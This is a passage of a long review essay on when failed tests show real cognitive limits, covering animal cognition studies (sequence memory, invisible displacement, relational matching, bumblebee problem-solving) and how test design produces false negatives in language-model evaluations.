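One study rarely establishes a limit, so researchers need to see one another's failures. Many of those failures are never published. In the survey mentioned earlier, from *The hidden side of animal cognition research* (Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton, 2021), researchers' median estimate was that 80% of their studies had been or would be published. Seventeen said all of them, and 23 said half or fewer. Respondents cited inconclusive results, design flaws and a lack of time or money about as often as negative results when explaining why studies went unpublished. Sixteen blamed journals, reviewers or editors. One wrote that it is "next to impossible to publish negative results in animal cognition".

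Five researchers mentioned dropping studies because the animals couldn't learn the basic procedure. These failures are among the most directly relevant to cognitive limits, but they are hard to interpret because the animals never reached the real test.

Even if 80% of studies are published, the share of negative results that are published could be much lower, depending on which studies make up the other 20%. Suppose that half of all studies have negative results, and that every unpublished study is one of these. Then journals publish 60% of negative results. If only 30% of studies have negative results, journals publish a third of them. The real share may be lower still, because people remember their published work more easily and only about a fifth of the researchers who received the survey completed it.

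*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) uses a mathematical model to show why this share matters. In the model, scientists test a claim repeatedly, and readers update their belief by Bayes' rule after each published result, unaware that some negative results are missing. In one example, a false claim gets a positive result 20% of the time and a true claim 60% of the time, and journals publish every positive result but only 10% of negative ones.

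Suppose researchers test whether crows have an ability that they actually lack. Out of 100 experiments, 20 will be positive and 80 negative, but readers will see all 20 positive results and only eight negative ones. Each positive result triples the odds in readers' minds (0.6 ÷ 0.2), and each negative one halves them (0.4 ÷ 0.8). Readers will therefore become almost certain that crows have the ability. With these error rates, belief tends to move towards the truth only if journals publish more than about 40% of negative results. Other error rates would give a different threshold, but the two guesses based on the survey, 60% and a third, fall on either side of this one.

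Some failures may be missing from the published record. Farrar, Altschul and colleagues examined 63 papers on physical cognition and found that between 10% and 17% contained negative claims, depending on the definition, so journals do publish failures. But noticeably fewer *p*-values fell just above 0.05 than just below it, which suggests that some non-significant results were missing or that researchers had nudged them under the threshold. None of the 15 papers solely on crows and their relatives contained a clearly negative claim. These birds may simply be good at the tasks, but anyone looking for the limits of their understanding would have found almost no evidence in these papers.

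Schweinfurth and Frommen agree that hiding true negative results distorts the literature. They still think peer-reviewed journals should publish negative findings only if they are likely to be true. One reason is that more publications would leave readers less time to judge each one, particularly when the species or the field is unfamiliar.

Others want much more to be published. Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues (2025) call on scientists to share all rigorous studies, whatever the result, in *Ending publication bias*, a statement that draws mainly on biomedical research. They cite an analysis of 215 neuroscience journals, 180 of which didn't explicitly welcome null studies. Only 14 seemed to accept null studies without extra conditions, such as stronger evidence than for a positive result.

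Neither side wants journals full of careless work, but they disagree about whether a negative result should have to meet a special standard. Schweinfurth and Frommen's rule has a serious drawback, because a weak experiment can produce a lucky pass as well as an uninformative failure. If journals reject weak experiments when the animal fails but accept them when it passes, the literature will still overrepresent abilities relative to limits, even if every negative result in it is correct.

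Judging the design before anyone knows the result would be fairer. In a *registered report*, a journal reviews a study's plan and commits to publishing the study whatever the result. At that stage, reviewers can insist on positive controls and an adequate sample, which addresses most of Schweinfurth and Frommen's concerns. Curry and colleagues report that this format substantially increased the proportion of null findings in some psychology journals, though they accept that it doesn't suit every kind of research.

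Researchers also disagree about whether selective publication can be efficient. De Winter and Happee (2013), in *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective*, simulated a science that published only results differing significantly from the pooled estimate so far, and found that it needed fewer publications to reach an accurate estimate. Van Assen, van Aert and colleagues (2014), in *Why Publishing Everything Is More Effective than Selective Publishing*, replied that publishing everything did better in the same scenario. Its advantage was larger when there was no true effect, which is the case that matters most for research on limits. Neither simulation tested Schweinfurth and Frommen's rule, which selects negative results by quality rather than statistical significance.

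### What mistakes cost the animals

*Interdisciplinary Animal Research Ethics* points out that when failures go unpublished, other scientists may unknowingly repeat the same unsuccessful experiments and use more animals as a result. Sansom, Bogani and colleagues (2024), in *Negative equity*, make the same argument for sharing inconclusive or unremarkable data.

But publishing a false negative can harm animals too, as with the studies of live transport that are too small to detect its effects. Suppose a way of transporting animals injures 3% of them. A study that follows 50 animals has a 22% chance of seeing no injuries. If someone then reports that the method is safe and a company uses it for a million animals, the method will injure about 30,000 of them.

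The danger in this example comes more from the word "safe" than from publishing the result. A study that finds no injuries among 50 animals can rule out only injury rates above about 6%. If the researchers say so, by reporting confidence intervals as Schweinfurth and Frommen advise, the study does little harm and may be useful. Ten studies of that size would almost certainly include some injuries between them, but nobody could combine the results if each team left its own unpublished.

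A false alarm can also lead a company to change a harmless procedure and spend money that could have helped animals in some other way. If missing a harm is ten times as bad as taking a precaution that would prevent it, the precaution is worth taking whenever the probability of harm is above 10%.

The same reasoning applies to claims about what animals can understand. Suppose hens fail a test of whether they can learn to anticipate a painful procedure, and farmers could spare them any dread by removing the signs that it is coming. If the test were no better than the first version of the crow's test of causal reasoning, a 0.5 probability that hens have the ability would fall only to 0.35, and farmers should still remove the signs. If the test had good positive controls, the probability would fall to 0.08, and the precaution would no longer be worth taking.

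## Limits that researchers have proposed, and how well they stand

A few of the proposed limits have enough data to check against Howard and Barron's criteria. The one with the most data concerns memory for the order of events.

### Memory for order

People can easily tell a red light followed by a green one from a green light followed by a red one. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) brings together 108 experiments on how well 14 species of birds and mammals do this with lights, sounds and other stimuli. The animals learned slowly and made many errors. In one experiment, pigeons had to respond to the sequence AB but not to AA, BA or BB, where A and B were lights of different colours, and they needed about 1,000 trials with each sequence to reach 85% correct. People given the same task by Ghirlanda and colleagues passed 95% within 25 trials.

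Ghirlanda and colleagues included only experiments with stimuli that the animals could identify and procedures that animals master easily when there is just one stimulus. Some of the experiments also contain a good control. In one, pigeons learned to tell BAB from AAA with 95% accuracy in about 300 trials, but hardly improved at telling BAB from AAB in about 2,000. Poor eyesight or a lack of appetite should have affected performance on both problems.

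The proposed limit is that animals keep no accurate record of the order of arbitrary stimuli and rely instead on memories that fade. They can still learn to tell sequences apart to some extent, as pigeons that reach 85% do. Ghirlanda and colleagues allow that some animals have evolved special abilities for particular sequences, such as birdsong.

In their model, each stimulus leaves a trace in memory, which grows towards a maximum of 1 while the stimulus is present and fades towards 0 afterwards. Suppose a trace covers 80% of the remaining distance to 1 whenever its stimulus appears, and loses half its strength while the other stimulus is present. After the sequence AB, the trace of A has risen to 0.8 and fallen to 0.4, while the trace of B is at 0.8. The animal has no record that A came first, but it can use the fact that A's trace is weaker.

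The model assumes that two sequences are harder to tell apart when they leave similar traces. With these numbers, we can calculate how far each sequence is from AB, and compare that with a memory that records exactly which stimulus came first and which came second:

| Sequence | Trace of A | Trace of B | Distance from AB with fading traces | Distance from AB with an exact record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
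| AA | 0.96 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.4 |
| BA | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 2.0 |
| BB | 0 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 1.4 |

An animal with fading traces should find AA the easiest to tell from AB, and BB the hardest. An animal with an exact record should find BA the easiest, because it differs from AB in both positions. Dogs and pigeons found AA the easiest and BB the hardest, as expected if they rely on fading traces.

### Signature testing

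Alex Taylor and colleagues (2022) recommend looking for this kind of evidence, an approach they call *signature testing*. Researchers work out which errors, biases and limits each possible mental process would produce, and then check which pattern the animal shows, as well as whether it passes.

A specific pattern of errors is more informative than failure alone because it has fewer possible causes. A pigeon might fail to reach 90% correct because it is bored or because its traces are fading, so the failure does little to distinguish the two explanations. But boredom gives no reason to expect BB to be harder than BA, and BA harder than AA. If boredom made all six possible orders of difficulty equally likely, it would produce this predicted order a sixth of the time. If fading traces would produce it 90% of the time, then finding it has a likelihood ratio of 5.4 in favour of fading traces.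 Finding it independently in a second species would raise the ratio to about 29.

The pattern also has to be one that rival explanations don't predict. An animal that noticed only the last stimulus would confuse AB with BB too. But it would find AA and BA equally easy, so the difference in difficulty between them is the more useful part of the result.

Ghirlanda and colleagues found other signs that animals rely on memory traces. If the first stimulus lasts much longer than the second, its trace has more time to grow, which should make AB harder to tell from BA. Pigeons trained with stimuli of equal length got about half the trials right after 7,000 trials, when guessing would give 16%. When the first stimulus lasted eight times as long as the second, they got only about a quarter right after 9,000 trials. Zebra finches that had learned to respond to ABA but not to BAA treated the new sequence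 BABA like ABA, and BBAA like BAA. This would be surprising if the birds had learned a rule about the whole pattern, but it makes sense if the first item's trace has mostly faded by the end of the sequence.

Across 68 data sets, the model's predictions were off by an average of 5.9 percentage points. Ghirlanda and colleagues adjusted the rates of growth and fading separately for each experiment, which makes the close fit weaker evidence for the model. Watanabe and Tsuji (2026), in *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task*, add that nobody had compared the model with explicit alternatives, such as rule learning, within each species.

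### Bonobos, chimpanzees and budgerigars

None of the 108 experiments tested apes. Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023), in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, gave four bonobos a similar task on a touchscreen. The whole screen turned one of two colours, A or B, for a second and then, after a short gap, turned A or B again. The bonobos had to press one button after AB and another after AA, BA or BB. After an average of 2,370 trials, they were still right about half the time on all four sequences. Five students averaged 79% correct after about 22 trials.

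These figures are weaker evidence for the limit than the pigeons' errors. Half the trials were AB, and the other three sequences made up a sixth each. A bonobo that remembered only the last colour, and pressed the AB button whenever that colour was B, would have been right on about 83% of its first attempts. Two of the bonobos had already shown that they could remember a single colour, scoring 85% and 88% when they had to match one as soon as it disappeared. So a poor memory for order doesn't explain why the bonobos stayed near 50%. They may never have worked out how the colours related to the buttons. A student could also have reached the 80% pass mark by using only the last colour.

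The scoring causes another problem. After an error, the program repeated the same sequence until the bonobo pressed the right button, and Lind and colleagues included these repeats in the scores. An animal that guessed, and always switched after an error, would score 67% without learning anything about the sequences. An animal that guessed and tended to repeat its errors would score below 50%. This may be why one bonobo, Kanzi, scored over 60% on every sequence, while another, Maisha, scored 31% on AB.

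Lind and colleagues also looked for evidence of fading traces. They showed two bonobos two pictures, one after the other, for varying lengths of time, then let them choose among those two pictures and two others. When the bonobos chose a picture they had just seen, it was usually the second (156 times out of 210). The model also predicts that they should choose a picture more often when it is shown for longer, but the researchers found no significant effect of duration. They called the test uninformative, which is fair, because each bonobo had only 20 trials with each combination of durations.

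In *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025) object that arbitrary sequences give an animal no reason to pay attention to order. They used an upright tube from which food dropped into a closed box unless a paper towel was already blocking the way. A chimpanzee watched an experimenter put two things into the tube, one after the other. If the towel went in before the food, the chimpanzee could get the food by pointing to the tube. After any other sequence, its better choice was to point to a box with a less attractive reward.

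No chimpanzee learned this within the planned 300 trials, but one, Masindi, succeeded after 324. Reindl and colleagues had also planned an arbitrary version, in which the food came from a separate box, but only two chimpanzees reached it, and they did too few trials for a comparison. Children were right on 78% of trials when the towel's position had a visible purpose, but on only 52% when the connection was arbitrary. They did not do equally well on both versions until age 11. Adults' quick success with arbitrary sequences may therefore depend partly on years of experience with letters, numbers and instructions.

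Lind, Wartel and colleagues argue in their reply, *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis* (2025), that one slow success among 13 chimpanzees supports the proposed limit. Masindi could also have succeeded by keeping track of what was in the tube, without remembering what had gone in first. Lind and colleagues would rather compare errors than count trials, and this would test apes better than either of these experiments did. An animal with fading memory traces should easily tell AB from A alone, have more trouble telling AB from BA, and have the most trouble telling AB from B alone. An animal with an exact memory should find all three about equally easy.

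Results from budgerigars are harder to reconcile with the proposed limit. In an earlier experiment by Michelle Spierings and Carel ten Cate, budgerigars learned to tell sounds in the pattern XYX from sounds in the pattern XXY. Five of six birds could then do the same with completely new sounds from the first time they heard them, so they can't have been relying on memorised sequences of those sounds. Ghirlanda and colleagues' analysis included an earlier phase of this experiment, but not the test with new sounds.

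Watanabe and Tsuji repeated the experiment with pictures. Two of their four budgerigars still had not learned the task after 10,068 and 17,194 trials. A third learned the first set of sequences but not the second. The fourth, Zeze, learned both sets but couldn't apply the pattern to new pictures. By contrast, eight of ten students learned the task within 140 trials and then made no errors with new pictures.

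Zeze's errors suggest that the bird relied on where certain pictures appeared and ignored which ones matched. When one picture was in the middle of a sequence, Zeze chose the XYX key 86% of the time, whether or not the sequence had that pattern. When the same picture came last, Zeze chose that key only 23% of the time.

Watanabe and Tsuji suggest that budgerigars' ability depends on hearing, perhaps because they keep learning new calls throughout their lives. But the birds in the earlier experiment had to respond or hold back, whereas the birds tested with pictures had to choose between two keys, so the pictures may not be the only reason for the different results. There is good evidence that many birds and mammals remember arbitrary order poorly. The claim that only humans can represent order accurately is much less secure, because budgerigars succeeded with sounds and no experiment has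 yet tested apes well.

### Food that moves out of sight

Many animals can find food after they watch someone hide it. In an *invisible displacement* test, the experimenter puts the food in a small container, moves the container behind one of several screens, secretly leaves the food there, and shows the animal the empty container. The animal has to work out that the food is behind that screen.

The easier version, in which the animal sees the food itself go behind a screen, is a built-in positive control because it uses the same food, screens and way of searching. Bastos and Taylor noted that lemurs pass this version but fail when the container moves, and Kelly Jaakkola and colleagues found the same pattern in dolphins in 2010.

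The control doesn't account for the extra time the harder version takes, or for the chance that the container itself may distract the animal. An experimenter can check for this by moving an empty container around in the easier version too.

An animal can also pass without keeping track of the hidden object. Dogs seemed to understand invisible displacement until Emma Collier-Baker and colleagues showed in 2004 that they tended to search next to wherever the experimenter had left the container. When the container was not left beside the correct hiding place, the dogs no longer succeeded, which suggests they were following a simple rule of searching near the container.

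Researchers disagree about which species have really passed. In a 2014 review, Jaakkola found the evidence convincing only for great apes, while Bastos and Taylor also credit parrots and members of the crow family. For the species that fail, though, this is one of the better-supported limits, because researchers have tested several of those species with a control that differs from the main test in little more than whether the food is visible.

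### Capuchins and uncertainty

Research on monkeys' awareness of their own uncertainty shows that an easier task can be a good control and still miss a difference in motivation. In a typical experiment, a monkey can classify a pattern of dots as sparse or dense, or skip the trial. A correct answer earns food, and a wrong one brings a delay. Rhesus monkeys, like people, tend to skip the patterns that are hardest to classify, but capuchin monkeys rarely skip any.

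In 2009, Michael Beran, J. David Smith and colleagues gave capuchins the same kind of patterns with a different third option, which earned food if the pattern had medium density. The capuchins used this option readily, so they could recognise the patterns near the boundary and manage three responses. They still made little use of the option to skip.

Smith and colleagues (2018) interpret the capuchins' mixed record as a meaningful failure. One reason to take this seriously is that capuchins are good at forming associations. If skipping required only an association between middling patterns and delays, capuchins should have learned to skip as well, so their failure would be evidence that rhesus monkeys are doing something more sophisticated.

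However, a correct "middling" response earned food, while skipping only moved the monkey to the next trial. A capuchin that guesses between two answers still gets food half the time, so it may know that it is uncertain and prefer to guess. If so, it should skip more often when guesses rarely succeed, such as when there are six possible answers. In 2014, Beran and colleagues tried tasks in which guesses were unlikely to succeed, and most of the capuchins skipped some trials, though less often than rhesus monkeys. This explanation correctly predicted a new result, so it deserves some weight. The evidence now suggests that capuchins are less inclined than rhesus monkeys to act on uncertainty, but not that they are unable to detect it.

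### Relations between relations

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli proposed a much broader limit in *Darwin's mistake* (2008). They argue that other animals can respond to relations they perceive, such as two things looking alike, but that only humans can reason about relations between relations. Researchers often test this with relational matching, in which an animal sees two circles, for example, and must then choose two squares over a triangle and a star. The correct answer contains no circles, so the animal has to match the pairs by the relation "same".

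Part of their argument concerns how the number of pictures in a display affects performance. Pigeons and baboons can learn to distinguish 16 identical pictures from 16 different ones, but they do much worse when each display has only a few pictures. An animal with a concept of sameness should apply it to two pictures as easily as to 16, whereas an animal that responds to how varied a display looks should find two harder. A common measure of variety is entropy, which is 0 bits for any number of identical pictures and log₂ *n* bits for *n* different ones. Sixteen different pictures therefore have an entropy of 4 bits, but two have only 1 bit, which is much closer to the 0 bits of identical pictures.

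Critics can point to animals that have since passed relational matching with pairs. In 2011, Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson reported that six of 29 baboons had learned the task after thousands of trials. In 2015, Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows could do it without being trained on it, after they had learned to match items by features such as colour and shape.

These successes don't prove that the animals can reason about relations between relations, because an animal could pass by matching a pair with no variety to another pair with no variety, which only requires comparing two amounts of variety. But such a shortcut would also make the other 23 baboons' failures weaker evidence that they lack this ability.

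The failures may also reflect what animals notice first. Reindl and colleagues point out that young children do badly at relational matching because they prefer to match the objects themselves. Four-year-olds could pass after practice with a simpler matching task, without verbal instructions, so their earlier failure did not reliably show what they could do. Other four-year-olds did better when the problem was part of a story about causes and effects.

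There is good evidence that pigeons and baboons often respond to variety. The claim that only humans can reason about relations between relations goes well beyond that evidence, because it covers many species and kinds of relation that researchers have barely tested.

### Bumblebees and small brains

People also infer limits from anatomy, such as a small number of neurons. In June 2026, Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues reported in *Science* that bumblebees could solve a problem similar to the one Köhler gave his chimpanzees, which stacked boxes to reach a banana. A bee has about a million neurons and a chimpanzee about 2.8 billion, according to Nautilus' *Bumblebees Have Chimp-Like Problem-Solving Abilities Despite Tiny Brains* (2026).

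In the training Prisco describes in *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment*, the bees first found sugar in an artificial blue flower on the floor, with a foam ball nearby. The researchers then put the ball on top of the flower, and the bees learned to push it off. For the test, the flower was on the ceiling, above one of four pits in the floor. The chamber was too low for flying but too high for a standing bee to reach the ceiling. To reach the flower, a bee could roll the ball into the pit below and climb onto the ball. Each bee had a single test of up to 15 minutes, according to the researchers' data page, *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026). Of the fully trained bees, 75% succeeded.

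Bumblebees seem to enjoy rolling balls, so they might have solved the problem by accident, or simply steered the ball towards a flower they could see. The researchers therefore put a barrier between the ball and the flower. Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* reports that 16 of 22 bees (73%) still succeeded. In another experiment, the flower was in one of two compartments, and the bees couldn't see it from where the ball started. They overwhelmingly took the ball to the correct side, writes the biologist Nichola Raihani in *Can bees stop doing stuff, please?*

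Raihani finds these experiments hard to dismiss, but doubts that the bees reasoned their way to the solution. The University of Oulu's announcement, *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, quotes Bhambore as saying that the bees "had never been trained to roll the ball". They had, however, learned to push a ball aside to get sugar. Raihani thinks their success depended on this association, because bees without the training never solved the problem.

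One such group had met only the flower, and the other had met neither the flower nor the ball. Loukola instead attributes their failure partly to a fear of new objects. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because neither group had seen the ball before. To find out, researchers would need to test bees that were used to the ball and knew it could move, but had never moved it to get food.

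An association between moving the ball and getting food also doesn't explain how the bees knew where to take the ball. But the ball and the flower had been together during training, so the bees may simply have been trying to bring them together again, which wouldn't require an understanding of height. In Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*, Bhambore said the next step is to see whether bees can tell a useful object from a useless one. If they moved a flat disc under the flower as readily as a ball, they probably wouldn't understand why the ball helps.

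Some of the failures are also misleading. A few bees ignored the ball, hung from the ceiling and tried to drink from the flower. Bhambore said the researchers couldn't record this as a success, although those bees had arguably found a better solution.

The study is a good reason not to infer from a small brain alone that an animal can't solve a problem. Loukola went further and told Scientific American that the number of neurons "is not correlating with cognitive abilities". Results from one species can refute the claim that only large brains can solve a particular problem, but not a correlation across many species, such as the one MacLean and colleagues found between brain size and self-control.

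In NPR's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026), Loukola says he doesn't know what bumblebees' limits are but hasn't reached them yet. The bees' success rate fell only from 75% to 73% when the barrier hid the flower, so researchers would probably have to make the task much harder to find a limit.

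## Failures of language models that came from the test

Some proposed limits of language models also turned out to depend on how researchers tested the models. A language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Researchers test a model by giving it a text, called a prompt, and scoring what it writes, or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to different continuations.

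### Anthropocentric bias

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024; final version in *Computational Linguistics*, March 2026), Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily ask whether a model passed a test without having the capacity being tested, but seldom ask whether it failed despite having it. Morgan's canon encourages the same uneven treatment of animals. They think researchers have a respectable motive for treating models this way, because attributing human qualities to models without evidence may be the more irresponsible mistake, but they don't think one bias corrects another.

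*Anthropocentric bias* means judging models by human standards without justifying them, or denying that models have a capacity because they don't show it the way humans do. One form is assuming that a model that fails a test always lacks the capacity being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe three other causes of failure: task demands, too little computation, and interference between processes inside the network.

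One proposed example of a task demand comes from letter puzzles. If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become? In 2023 Webb and colleagues reported that models matched or beat the average person on several kinds of analogy, including this one. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and found that the models did worse. They took this as evidence that the models lack a general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do unreliably unless they can run a program. People have to keep track of the steps too, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet. Webb and colleagues' explanation can be tested by letting a model run a program to do the counting. If counting is the obstacle, the model should then solve the shuffled puzzles.

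A model can also fail because it does too little calculation before it answers. Many problems that take several steps are too hard for a model that has to answer at once, but it may solve them if it writes out the steps first. In 2025 Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal calculation before choosing a word. One test sentence described someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars" as the missing word, and after more it correctly favoured "glow sticks". The model and the question were the same each time, so the early wrong answer was a false negative.

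Interference is harder to detect. Nanda and colleagues studied small networks that learned clock-face addition, in which 9 plus 5 is 2. A network could develop a general method and still get new sums wrong, because answers it had memorised earlier in training interfered. The researchers knew this because they examined the network's internal calculations. Without such evidence, a defender of the model could blame interference for any failure.

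Another form of the bias is to discount a model's success because it didn't solve the problem as a human would. Millière and Rathkopf call this *mechanistic chauvinism*. A model that learns a general method of addition can add, even if people use a different method. Its method works for new numbers, whereas a model that had only memorised a huge table of sums would fail on sums outside the table. Whether a model can add therefore depends on how widely its method works, which researchers can find out only by testing new cases.

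### Asking in a less demanding way

Hu and Frank (2024) ran an early experiment on these demands, *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Young children often fail a complex version of a task but pass a simpler one, and Hu and Frank expected less capable models to suffer from extra demands in the same way. They tested 13 models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that a network learns. For each of four abilities, they compared a more demanding method with a less demanding one:

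| Ability | More demanding method | Less demanding method | Larger gap for smaller models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Write the missing digits in a pattern | Compare the probabilities of set answers | Yes (*p* = 0.009) |
| Reflective reasoning | Write the answer to a trick question | Compare the probabilities of the right answer and a tempting wrong one | Not significant |
| Word prediction | Answer a question about which word comes next | Measure the probability of the word directly | Yes (*p* = 0.005) |
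| Grammar | Answer a question about which of two sentences is better | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | Yes (*p* = 0.046) |

Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points in its training. Analogical reasoning and word prediction appeared earlier with the less demanding methods, so a researcher who used only the demanding ones would have concluded that both abilities developed later than they did. The gap between the results of the two kinds of method didn't always vary with model size. In the Pythia family, for example, it hardly changed on most of the tests.

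In one of the trick questions, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat's price is $3, but the right answer is $1.50. A model that guesses will be right half the time if it only has to favour one of these two answers, but almost never if it has to write its own. A model with no capacity for reflective reasoning could therefore show a large gap between the two methods. The small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but had a much stronger preference for unusual answers. An easier method can raise a test's false-positive rate as well as its sensitivity. The grammar tests avoid this problem because guessing gives 50% with either method.

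How to interpret a failure also depends on what the researcher wants to know. A model that gives grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones has learned a good deal about grammar, even if it can't answer questions about it. But for someone who wants a model to correct students' essays, failing to answer such questions shows that the model lacks the ability they need.

*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) tested models, including the newer Llama 3, in three ways. It asked them about pairs of sentences, compared the probabilities they gave the sentences, and trained a simple classifier to tell good sentences from bad ones using the numbers inside the network. On syntax, the classifier scored 97%, while the models scored 56.1% when asked. Comparing probabilities generally gave results in between. Models with extra training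 in following instructions gave better answers about grammar, but the classifier did about equally well on models with and without that training. The extra training therefore seems to have helped the models use information they already contained.

He and colleagues go too far when they suggest that the classifier could be a reliable ground truth for what a model can do. Two colours might produce different recordings from a pigeon's eye even if the pigeon never used the difference. The classifier shows that the model contains information about grammar, but not that the model can use it when it writes.

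### Training for humans but not for models

In the sentence "The dogs that the man feeds are hungry", the verb "are" has to agree with "dogs", not the nearer word "man". Agreement becomes harder to follow when several clauses are nested inside one another. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models on difficult sentences of this kind.

Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no introduction to the task. As Millière and Rathkopf describe, Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts to make the conditions more alike. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people were given.

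One objection is that the examples taught the models the grammar, when the aim was to find out whether they already knew it. But the same objection applies to the people's training, and a few examples are very little to learn nested agreement from. The original comparison had the same fault as the studies of caged apes and uncaged children, in which the subjects differed in more than species. Lampinen's result removes the evidence for a human advantage on this test, but it doesn't show that people and models process nested sentences in the same way.

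### False beliefs and the word "thinks"

Researchers have also given language models written versions of the false-belief tests used with children. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-4 solved about as many of 40 newly written tests as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman found that small changes to such tests could make a model fail. In one standard test, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that the person would know what was in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* points out that a model that learns only from text has never seen a transparent bag.

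Another possible explanation is that models learn what typical false-belief stories look like and respond to the type of story. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) examined this in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* by giving 17 models 12 stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and another character moves it. The first character sees the move in some versions but not in others. The last line is either "X thinks the book is in the …" or "X goes to get the book from the …", and the model's answer is the place it gives the higher probability. The order in which the story mentions the places also varies, which makes 192 versions in total.

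Some of the most informative results come from base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no later training in following instructions. These are the results for three sizes of a base model called OLMo 2:

| Parameters | Last line | Correct, character missed the move | Correct, character saw the move | Effect of what the character saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | "goes" | 4% | 100% | 4 points |
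| 7 billion | "thinks" | 56% | 69% | 25 points |
| 13 billion | "goes" | 54% | 90% | 44 points |
| 13 billion | "thinks" | 94% | 19% | 13 points |
| 32 billion | "goes" | 83% | 75% | 58 points |
| 32 billion | "thinks" | 98% | 35% | 33 points |

The last column, calculated from the other two scores, shows how much more often the model chose the old place when the character had missed the move than when the character had seen it. A model that ignored what the character saw would score 0, and a perfect model would score 100.

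People were right on 83% of the false-belief versions, so a researcher who used only those versions and the word "thinks" would have rated the 13-billion-parameter model above people. But that model also chose the old place 81% of the time when the character had watched the move, so its high score came mostly from a general preference for the old place. A researcher who used only the word "goes" could have underrated the 7-billion-parameter model. Its answers showed some sensitivity to what the character knew when the wording was "thinks", but with "goes" it nearly always chose the object's real location, seemingly regardless of what the character knew.

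Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that models learn this from ordinary usage, since people tend to say that somebody "thinks" something when it may be false and "knows" it when it is true. To test this, the researchers measured how one model's internal activity differed between the two wordings, then added that difference while the model processed the "goes" stories. The model became more accurate on false beliefs and less accurate on true ones, as it would have if it had read "thinks". This is good evidence that the word itself changes the answers.

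Across all 17 models, the wording affected larger models at least as much as smaller ones. Training in following instructions reduced the effect, but further training in reasoning increased it. Adults also find the true-belief stories slightly harder, though the difference is much smaller than in the models. These stories don't require knowing what a transparent bag looks like, so a lack of visual experience can't explain these errors, although it may have contributed to GPT-3.5's.

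Even if a model passed every version, a sceptic could object that it wasn't reasoning about minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied how the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct solves false-belief tasks. One set of components tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and another retrieves the answer. A photograph can be out of date in much the same way as a belief, and the researchers conclude that general mechanisms contribute a good deal to the model's success, though it may also have some specific to beliefs.

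This would be a poor reason to dismiss the success, because a mechanism that works for many kinds of outdated information is more useful than one that works only for a familiar type of story. But it counts against the idea that the model must have a specialised faculty for understanding minds.

### Letters and pictures

Before a language model receives text, a program splits it into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a number. It might split "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry". The numbers don't show how the word is spelled, so to count the r's, the model must rely on what it has learned about spelling elsewhere. A model that gets the answer wrong may still be able to count. An experimenter can check by putting spaces between the letters, which usually gives each letter its own token. Beck made a similar change to a test when he raised the strings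 off the table.

Pictures now seem to be a bigger obstacle than letters. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 short problems meant to be easy for people and gave them to 18 models without tools. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). One of the 18 models assigned these causes, but a second model from another company classified a similar share of the errors as visual (72%).

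The 73% is less striking given that 58% of the problems included a picture, but a problem with a picture still produced at least twice as many wrong answers, on average, as one without. Extra reasoning also helped much less with pictures. Reducing the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low lowered its score for consistently correct answers by 42 points on mathematics and rule-following, but by only 3 points on vision. This suggests that many failures on text come from too little computation, while most failures on pictures have another cause.

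Some tests are meant to measure vision, while in others vision is only a task demand. If a model miscounts keys on a ring because some of them overlap, the error is good evidence about its vision but weak evidence about its arithmetic. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 models on visual reasoning and attributed 53% of their 8,573 failed first attempts to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Missed cues were the leading cause of failure on its theory-of-mind questions (39%), so a low score there could easily be mistaken for poor understanding of other minds.

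Some of the visual failures may be real limits. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that eight models all failed 461 of 2,876 items in each of three attempts, including 61.8% of the counting items. It treats shared failures as stronger evidence of a limit than a single model's errors, which is reasonable when they cover so many items of one kind. But most models can also fail a single item because it is odd. Kelly and colleagues describe four closely related spatial problems, one of which 15 of the 18 models failed. That problem produced 78 failures in 108 attempts while the other three produced 11 between them, a pattern that a general lack of spatial ability wouldn't explain.

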